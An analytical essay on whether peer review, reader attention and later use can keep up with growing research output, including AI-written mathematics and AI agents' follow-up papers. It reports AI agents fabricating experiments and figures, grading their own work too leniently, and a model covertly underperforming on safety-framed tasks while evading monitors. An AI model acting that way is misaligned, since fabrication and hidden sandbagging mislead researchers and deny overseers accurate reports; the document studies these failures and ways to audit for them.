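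These figures are good evidence that the number of potential readers in these fields has kept pace with the number of papers, which is a common reply to worries about growth. But an author is not necessarily a competent or willing reader. More than half of the people who posted computer science papers on arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025, and about two thirds of the 2025 authors had arrived since 2021. These newcomers were not all beginners, since roughly three quarters of arXiv's newcomers in computer science between 2010 and 2024 had published elsewhere first. The studies did not measure whether reading time has also kept pace with the number of papers.

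### Reviewers' hours

Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers spent about 130 million hours on journal submissions in 2020. They assumed three reviews for each of 4.7 million published articles, two in a first round and one in a second, and two reviews for each of an estimated 3.8 million submissions that journals reviewed and rejected. This gives 21.8 million reviews, at about six hours each based on surveys of reviewers.

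Dividing the total time spent on peer review by the number of published articles gives 28 hours per article. Ten of those hours go to submissions that a journal rejected, so the reviews that lead to acceptance take about 18. By comparison, teams in the Institute for Replication's mass reanalysis averaged 13 active days per article.

The estimate can't show whether each paper is getting less review before publication, because it assumes the same number of reviews and hours for every paper. If the number of articles doubled, the estimated reviewing time would double too, whether or not reviewers had spent the extra hours.

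Moreno (2026), editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Complex Networks*, describes in *Peer Review at Capacity* having to send more invitations to get a suitable report and relying repeatedly on a few dependable colleagues. Moreno cites a study of biomedical journals in which 20 per cent of researchers did between 69 and 94 per cent of the reviewing. The same study found that total capacity could exceed demand under several assumptions, so the shortage may be of people with the right expertise who agree to review, rather than of researchers overall. Austrian social scientists surveyed for *The political economy of academic publishing* had received about 17 review requests each in 2019 and written seven or eight reviews, spending just over seven hours on each.

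When reviewers are scarce, a paper will usually still get its two reports, but they may be worse. Moreno warns that editors may use whichever reviewers are free, and that hurried reviewers can concentrate on presentation and miss a weak assumption. This loss of depth is much harder to measure than delays in review.

Acceptance times give some indication of how closely papers are reviewed. Hanson and colleagues found that in 2022 MDPI accepted papers an average of 37 days after submission, while several other publishers took more than 130. MDPI's times had also become very uniform, although some papers should need new experiments and others only small changes to the text. But much of the time between submission and acceptance is waiting, so a quick decision does not prove that the reviewers read less carefully.

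### Where readers' attention goes

Researchers do not record how long they spend reading published papers, so studies of attention mostly use citations, which, for the reasons given earlier, are a poor substitute.

*Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) traced yearly citations to papers in medicine, biology, chemistry and physics, concentrating on the most cited tenth. Citations typically peaked two to seven years after publication and then declined, more quickly for papers that had peaked more recently. When time was measured by the number of papers published in the discipline since the peak, instead of in years, the decline was about equally fast in every decade. This fits the idea that each new paper takes a similar small amount of attention from older ones, so older papers lose it faster when more new ones appear.

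The study scaled each paper's citations to its own peak, so a faster decline does not mean that papers receive fewer citations overall. The trend also depends on the definition of half-life. Half-lives have shortened if measured to the last year in which a paper gets at least half its peak citations, but not if measured to the first year in which it gets less than half. If the trend is real, it mainly shortens the time in which a check would be useful, and replications already tend to come late.

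Attention is also more concentrated in large fields. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 1 per cent received 8.6 per cent of the field's citations and the least cited half received 43.7 per cent. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent received 16.7 per cent and the bottom half a little over 20 per cent. In the largest fields, the most cited papers received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 per cent received about 17 per cent fewer.

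Chu and Evans suggest that readers who can't keep up make sense of new work by relating it to papers everyone already knows. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out other explanations. For example, fields tend to grow as they age, though field size still made a difference after Chu and Evans controlled for time. Their result is compatible with the long decline in the share of papers that are never cited, because a paper's first citation adds almost nothing to the share of all citations that goes to the less-cited half of papers.

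When attention is this unequal, the average is a poor guide to how much a typical paper gets. Suppose researchers in a field spend 10,000 hours a year reading its 1,000 new papers. The best-known 5 per cent get 120 hours each, or 6,000 hours in all, and the other 950 share the remaining 4,000. The number of papers and the total reading time then grow for 20 years at the rates in the first example, and the best-known 5 per cent still get 120 hours each.

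| | At the start | After 20 years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average paper | 10 hours | 6.8 hours | −32% |
| Best-known 5% | 120 hours | 120 hours | None |
| All other papers | 4.2 hours | 0.85 hours | −80% |

The average reading time per paper falls by a third, but most papers lose four fifths of theirs, while the best known lose none. If the best-known papers each received 130 hours of reading instead of 120, the rest would lose 91 per cent.

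This outcome depends on the number of well-known papers growing with the field. If readers kept concentrating on just 50 papers, at 120 hours each, the others would get 4.6 hours each, slightly more than at the start. The figures for electrical engineering fit the first, gloomier case better, because the top 1 per cent of papers took a larger share of citations as the field grew.

### How language models have affected output

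When research output grows because each author writes more, rather than because there are more authors, the number of potential readers does not grow with it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of growth in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts that a language model had helped to write, and treated the month of an author's first flagged abstract as the date that author started using one. Adopters then posted 36.2 per cent more papers on arXiv than similar authors who had no flagged abstracts, 52.9 per cent more on the biology site bioRxiv and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law.

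Part of this increase comes from the way the study dated adoption. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) point out in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the month before an author's first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper, so it is more likely to be a month when the author posted few papers or none. The comparison therefore starts from an unusually low month, and output seems to rise afterwards even if nothing has changed. When they replaced the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", the apparent gain was just as large.

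In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the increase. When they included authors who would adopt later in the comparison group, which cancels the distortion, a gain of about 7 per cent remained, which they regard as a lower bound. Adopters' output was 17 to 25 per cent higher in early 2024 than in early 2022, but a general rise in posting could account for some of that. They do not claim that any of these figures measures the causal effect of language models.

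If every researcher's output rose by 36 per cent and reading time stayed the same, time per paper would fall by about a quarter. With a 7 per cent rise, it would fall by 6 to 7 per cent. The 7 per cent figure is safer for the period studied, but the models used then were much weaker than those in use now.

Newer evidence is mixed. In computer science, Li and colleagues found that authors active on arXiv in both 2021 and 2025 increased their average output by 41 per cent, with credit for each paper divided among its co-authors. Newcomers wrote much less, so the average over all authors hardly changed. In mathematics, *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) reports that single-author submissions rose 55 per cent, from 8,450 to 13,070 in 2026. The top 1 per cent of authors increased their share of all authorships from 5.4 to 6.5 per cent. Neither study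 shows how much of the change is due to AI, but a rise in single-author papers is what one would expect if a model can now do some of a co-author's work.

Language models have also made it harder to decide quickly what to read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers written without a model's help, but a lower chance for papers written with one. Readers who treat polished prose as a sign of careful research could now be misled.

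### Conference reviewing and arXiv's new rule

The pressure on reviewers is easiest to see at machine-learning conferences. ICLR received 7,243 submissions for 2024, and its reviewers wrote about 28,000 reports, or nearly four per submission. At the same rate, the nearly 24,000 submissions to ICML in 2026 would require more than 90,000 reports. If each report took six hours, reviewers would spend more than half a million hours writing them.

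Some reviewers now use language models for this work. Li and colleagues cite several studies of word choice that found signs of the models' writing in reviews as well as in manuscripts. These signs cannot show how much expert time has been lost. One reviewer may have studied a paper for six hours and used a model to tidy the English, while another pasted in the manuscript and submitted the output. An estimate like Aczel and colleagues' would count both as full reviews.

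Conferences have responded by making authors review. ICML 2026 and ICLR 2027 both adopted this requirement, and at ICLR an author may appear on at most one submission that has no eligible reviewer among its authors. This ties the supply of reviews to the number of submissions, and it recruits reviewers from the new authors who account for most of the growth. But it doesn't ensure that people who are required to review will spend six hours on each review, and language models make it easy to spend less.

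arXiv has restricted who can post instead. Before people can submit to an area of the site, they need an endorsement. Since January 2026, arXiv has given this automatically only to those who have both an institutional email address and an earlier paper in that area. Everyone else needs a personal endorsement.

This may reduce the number of papers from newcomers, but it will barely affect the most prolific authors. According to Li and colleagues, 0.8 per cent of arXiv's computer science authors in 2025 had more than four papers' worth of credit, and together they produced about 11 per cent of the papers. Nine in ten of these authors were already posting computer science papers there in 2021.

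### Whether readers can manage with less time

Spending less time on each paper would matter less if readers chose the right papers. There is some evidence that AI search spreads attention more widely. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 246 million visits to arXiv papers before and after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with people arriving from Google, Bing users began to open more books, slightly newer papers and papers with fewer citations. Authors who adopted language models also cited works with about 2 per cent fewer citations on average.

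These shifts go in the opposite direction from the concentration that Chu and Evans describe, but they are small. They also show only that people found a wider range of papers, not that people read them carefully.

It is also possible that most papers need little checking. *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017) argues that scientists have become good at judging papers by reading abstracts and scanning quickly, which helps science advance even though many results are unreliable. This is plausible for an expert reading within a narrow specialty. But a quick scan will not reveal a coding error or invented data, and it is less useful when weak papers are as well written as strong ones.

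The Institute for Progress's estimates for biomedicine better support the narrower claim that most papers are not worth the cost of replicating. But skipping those papers saves money only if someone can identify, soon after publication, the few that are worth replicating, which requires giving some attention to every paper.

Machine reading could help with that selection, and it is the only one of these remedies that can grow as fast as the number of papers. It found real errors in the audits described earlier, though experts still have to confirm them. GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 possible errors per machine-learning paper. If a similar checker flagged as many in each of the 4.7 million articles published in 2020, and an expert needed ten minutes to judge each one, the work would take about 3.7 million hours, less than 3 per cent of the time reviewers spent that year. At an hour each,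 it would take 17 per cent.

Editors could ask reviewers to judge the flags on new submissions as part of their reports. Usually no editor is available to arrange this for papers already in print, so their flags would go unchecked until a reader happened to take an interest.

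## Whether later use will catch errors in AI-generated research

AI systems now write whole research papers, sometimes hundreds at a time, and experts cannot read them all closely. One response is that they don't need to, because later use will expose the errors that matter. The argument has four premises:

1. If a result matters, someone will use it.
2. That use will depend on the result being true.
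3. If the result is false, users will notice a failure and trace it to the result.
4. They will do so before the error has caused harm.

If all four hold, the only errors left are ones that nobody relies on. In research by people, many uses don't depend on the finding, and many failures go unreported. AI could make the argument stronger or weaker, because AI systems can also be the users.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

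On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased internal model had written. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the manuscripts covered 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

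The first corrections came within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, usually a plus where there should be a minus. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

Neither Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) nor Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) says who found the error or how. If an outside reader found it, they must have gone almost straight to the faulty step. OpenAI's staff or one of its models may instead have found it in checks still running at the time of the release. Either way, there was hardly time for anyone to find it by building on the theorem after publication.

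OpenAI's model, however, had already built on the faulty construction in two further manuscripts, and neither use exposed the error before the company published all three. This is only one error, and a problem in one of the dependent manuscripts may eventually have exposed it.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts in the first few days. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) says the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an outdated citation. A company spokesperson said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised are 2.4 per cent of the release, but this is not an error rate, because nobody has said how many manuscripts had been examined by then.

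The proof assistant Lean had checked the main results of about 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42 per cent. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Signal Desk's summary of a report in The Verge, mathematicians said the code did not consistently match the manuscripts.

Nobody appears to have published a running count of how many manuscripts outsiders have checked. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 problems to extract useful ideas. An AI system did the first reading of each one, and Xie states that the survey does not verify the proofs and that nobody compiled any Lean code for it.

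The most thorough reported check covers 11 preprints, which Liu's references identify as part of the October release. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran their error-finding system, OSVerify, on these preprints and found mistakes in every one that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Liu, who helped to develop OSVerify, adds that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision. The 11 preprints are 1.5 per cent of the release, though specialists have certainly looked at others without publishing a report.

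### Whether anyone will use the result

Important results attract users quickly. One manuscript proves part of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues pointed to four other manuscripts in it that cited this result, and to a follow-up paper. Someone had also repeated the Lean check. The result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mismatch between it and the manuscript's claim. If every important AI result received this much attention, the first premise would be safe.

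Some manuscripts in the release of more than 100 AI-generated solutions to mathematical problems run to 200 pages. The mathematician Henry Wilton, who cares about at least a dozen of the problems, wrote in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that checking and digesting all the proofs would take months, and that the quality of the writing seemed to vary wildly. Kevin Buzzard told The Verge that the choice is between reading work that may be wrong, waiting for someone else to read it, and waiting for a formal proof. If most people wait for someone else, a result can remain unread even though many would like to use it.

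Some of the people best able to check the work may also refuse to do so. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, responded to the release by urging colleagues to stop working with OpenAI.

Even the people who produce the papers can have too many to check. At the University of Zurich, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott run a project that generated 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of a government policy. They didn't know how good the papers were because they couldn't afford enough skilled labour to review them all.

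In the earlier illustration for human research, a false finding with 20 independent users had a 37 per cent chance of exposure. If AI systems write ten times as many papers for the same users, each finding has two users on average, and the chance falls to 4 per cent. Users will concentrate on the results they consider most important, which makes errors in those results more likely to be exposed but leaves the others with fewer than two users on average.

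AI systems could make up the shortage by using the papers themselves. Whether they would expose errors depends on how they use them.

### Whether the use depends on the result being true

The best support for the second premise comes from mathematics, where a proof that relies on a false lemma is invalid. AI agents also tend to build directly on earlier output. Liu describes Pharos, a system in which agents keep a shared record of statements that a checker has accepted, so that later proofs can start from them.

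In one Pharos run, the agents found a new proof of a known theorem in about 20 hours. They recorded 273 accepted statements, and had to revoke one and prove it again. The final proof used only four of the statements. The other 269 may have helped rule out bad approaches, but the proof would still be correct if some of them were false.

Other proofs do depend on an earlier result. Xie used a lemma about circuits with three layers of logic gates, from one of OpenAI's manuscripts, to derive a result about circuits with any fixed number of layers. If the lemma were false, Xie's proof could still convince any reader who accepted the lemma without checking it.

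Such dependence can also spread doubt instead of removing it. One manuscript offers a proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, a famous open question. Leech and colleagues note that the proof relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three manuscripts had an independent 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, there would be a 14 per cent chance that the question was still open.

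In experimental research, AI follow-up studies may not test anything. A team at Carnegie Mellon University, working with scientists from US national laboratories, gave nine AI agents 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences and asked each agent to write a follow-up to every paper. *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents readily produced what looked like follow-up papers, but none met the standard the scientists had set. All the experiments could run on a computer, so the agents had what they needed to do them properly.

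An AI judge compared each of the 135 papers with the agent's code and records, first to check whether the work was honest, for example whether reported numbers came from recorded results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the same papers, reports that only 21 passed every part of this integrity check. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), some of the other 114 described experiments that had never taken place. Others gave figures that differed from the logs or described methods that conflicted with the code.

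These papers were extensions, the kind of later work that is supposed to reveal errors in the original. An agent that reports an experiment it never ran cannot discover that the original finding is false. If it invents a result that fits the original, readers will see another study that supports the finding.

The 114 failures vary widely in seriousness, because failing a single criterion was enough to count. Results also differed greatly between models. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check 11 times out of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol six times and Claude Opus 5.5 four times, while the other six agents never passed. The rate of defects may therefore fall quickly as models improve. However, the judge was also GPT-6 Astra, which may have been more lenient towards papers written the way it would write them.

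### Whether users will notice and trace the failure

AI agents have some advantages over people as users of research. When a result looks odd, an agent can recheck every input without worrying about the time or about offending a senior colleague, and it keeps a record of what it did. Companies can also run thousands of agents at once, so a hundred agents could use a finding that no person would have time to use.

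But a hundred copies of one model are less likely to expose an error than a hundred independent users. On the earlier illustrative numbers, the independent users have a 90 per cent chance. If the copies would all react to the error in the same way, they count as one user, and the chance is about 2 per cent. The actual chance will be somewhere in between, because the same model can give different answers when asked twice.

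Nie and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much repeated checking helps. They asked a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge the same solutions to competition problems many times. They rejected a solution if enough votes went against it, with the threshold set so that no more than 5 per cent of correct solutions would be lost. With 16 votes per solution, this rejected 38 per cent of the wrong ones, and adding more votes eventually stopped helping. If the model's misses had been independent, many more votes should have caught nearly all the errors, so the model must have judged some wrong solutions correct almost every time.

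How the copies divide the work also matters. In OSVerify, one copy goes through the solution piece by piece and proposes possible errors, and another judges whether each one is real and serious. With the same model and the same limit on false rejections, it caught 70 per cent of the wrong solutions. On research-level problems, the share rose from 36 to 58 per cent, which still left about two fifths of the wrong solutions undetected. Copies of a model can therefore miss the same errors partly because of how they were told to look for them.

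Models from different companies can also miss the same error. Liu describes a draft proof of a number theory conjecture that had been open for more than 55 years. Two of Anthropic's models and one of OpenAI's checked the proof in 12 separate rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the proof, although it was running GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than the OpenAI model that had missed the error. Liu co-wrote the draft and is a developer of OSVerify, and so had reason to report a case in which OSVerify did well.

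To catch an error, users must also be willing to blame the earlier paper when it is at fault. The Carnegie Mellon team looked at 64 of the agents' assessments of their own work and judged 58 of them too forgiving. An agent may be equally forgiving of an earlier paper by a copy of itself, though the study did not test this.

In some research, nothing visibly fails when a result is wrong, so anyone using it has to rely on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the judgement of AI models by asking them to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, and Baig and colleagues had tried several models, so the best model's score may have been partly luck. When Sarah Wang repeated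 the test in November 2026, newer models scored around chance or below it. Models now do very well at finding errors planted in finished papers, but that is a different task from choosing a promising proposal. The *TASTE* result matters most for research whose value nobody can confirm by running code or checking a proof.

Work can also be substandard without containing an error that a user could find. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when they were framed as capabilities research. It also reported that the model did not disclose the difference and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

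### Whether this will happen before harm is done

The three withdrawals took less than a day, while failed replications often appear years after the original study. When research is public and many people care about it, AI could greatly shorten that delay. A company that acts on its own AI's research also has good reason to notice mistakes, since it is the first to be harmed by them. It can usually reverse a decision, too.

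Later use is a weak check on research that nobody outside an AI company sees. Suppose the company's agents report that a new training method makes models less likely to deceive their users, and the company applies the method to its next model the same week. If the report is wrong, nobody outside the company can object, because they can't read it. Inside the company, those who use the research are mostly copies of the model that wrote the report. Deception is hard to observe, so the new model may seem to work well even if the method failed. By the time the company publishes the method, it may have trained and released two more models with it.

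The drug companies described earlier also kept their failed replications private, but they at least tested the findings with new laboratory experiments before relying on them.

Outsiders can lack a lot of information about AI-generated mathematics even after it is published. OpenAI released summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten results, and TechSpot points out that researchers have no access to the model. The model also kept producing proofs in private while mathematicians were still debating an earlier announcement.

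Published results can also do harm before anyone uses them. Signal Desk reports that mathematicians fear the release will wipe out grant proposals and the problems doctoral students are working on. A student who abandons a thesis because an AI system seems to have solved its central problem loses months of work, even if the solution later turns out to be wrong. That student was also one of the few people likely to have found the mistake.

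### Checking without waiting for use

Formal proof is the strongest alternative, but it works only for mathematics and some software, and people still have to check that the formal statement is the right one.

Translating theorem statements accurately into formal language is difficult. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that people translated into Lean by hand and then reviewed. AI models later found mistakes in the translations from 11 of the 50 papers. In another seven, the models found that the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind. OpenAI's 300 or so formalised results had been public for only a few days when critics began comparing the statements with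 the manuscripts.

Another option is to run an AI checker on every paper as soon as it appears. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the cheapest way to detect half of the errors planted in economics papers cost about one-ninetieth of what it had a year before. The best model detected 99 per cent of planted errors when each paper contained only one, but detection was worse in papers with several, which a careless AI author is likely to produce. The checkers' stated confidence was also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers people could safely leave unchecked.

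The Zurich project measured false alarms with Codex 5.5, an older model than the one that reached 99 per cent. By 6 September 2026, the project had run automated scans on all 1,000 of its own papers but was still analysing the results.

*KAPPA* (2026) combined Lean with AI agents and tested the system on three statistics papers with known errors in their proofs. The system found every published error and raised no false alarms. Three papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and two of the corrections may have been in the models' training data.

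A checker saves expert time even if it misses many errors. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the average number of papers an expert must read to find one sound paper:

papers read per sound paper = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) ÷ (p(1 − F))

Here p is the share of papers that are sound, T is the share of unsound papers the checker rejects, and F is the share of sound papers it wrongly rejects. Suppose one paper in ten is sound and the checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound papers. Without a checker, the expert reads ten papers for each sound one. Repeated voting, which rejects 36 per cent of unsound papers, lowers that to about seven, and OSVerify, which rejects 58 per cent, lowers it to about five. The 36 and 58 per cent rates came from a deliberately weak model, so current models should save the expert more reading.

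Calculating how many errors remain requires knowing T, which a checker cannot provide. Estimating T with planted errors may be misleading, because they may be easier to find than real ones. If all the available checkers miss the same kinds of errors, running more of them will make the papers look clean while those errors remain.

A random audit can measure what the checkers miss. The draw includes papers that nobody has used and papers that passed every automated check, and experts examine each one as thoroughly as they can. Suppose they examine 300 papers and find no serious error. If 1 per cent of all the papers had a serious error, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be

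0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the auditors can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of papers examined.

This holds only if the examination would have caught the errors. If it catches 60 per cent of them, finding none is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.7 per cent.

| Papers examined, no serious error found | Highest plausible rate if the check catches every error | Highest plausible rate if it catches 60% |
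|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The limit applies separately to each kind of error. Auditors who only rerun the code could examine 300 papers without learning anything about fabricated data.

An audit of this size costs about the same whether it covers a thousand papers or a million, so it is the only kind of expert checking that can keep up with AI output. It is still expensive. The teams that reanalysed economics papers spent an average of 13 active days on each, and at that rate 300 papers would take almost 18 working years. A large company or a government could pay for that, but a smaller audit can also be useful. About 420 of OpenAI's manuscripts have no Lean proof. If experts examined a random 50 of these and found no serious errors, then probably no more than 22 of the 420 would have one.

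Nie and colleagues' review of 11 OpenAI preprints shows why the choice must be random. They found mistakes in all 11. If they had chosen the preprints at random, this would imply with 95 per cent confidence that at least three quarters of all the manuscripts contained a mistake. But they chose preprints on central problems, where the proofs are probably longer and harder than average, so the result cannot be extended to the rest.

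Anyone who plans to rely on a particular paper should still check it, because an error rate does not show which papers are faulty. If 1 per cent of a million papers are seriously wrong, that is 10,000 papers. The estimate also applies only to the papers from which the sample was drawn, so auditors would need a new sample when a new model begins writing papers. In the Carnegie Mellon study, an average pass rate across all nine agents would have greatly understated GPT-6 Astra's performance and overstated that of the six agents that never passed.
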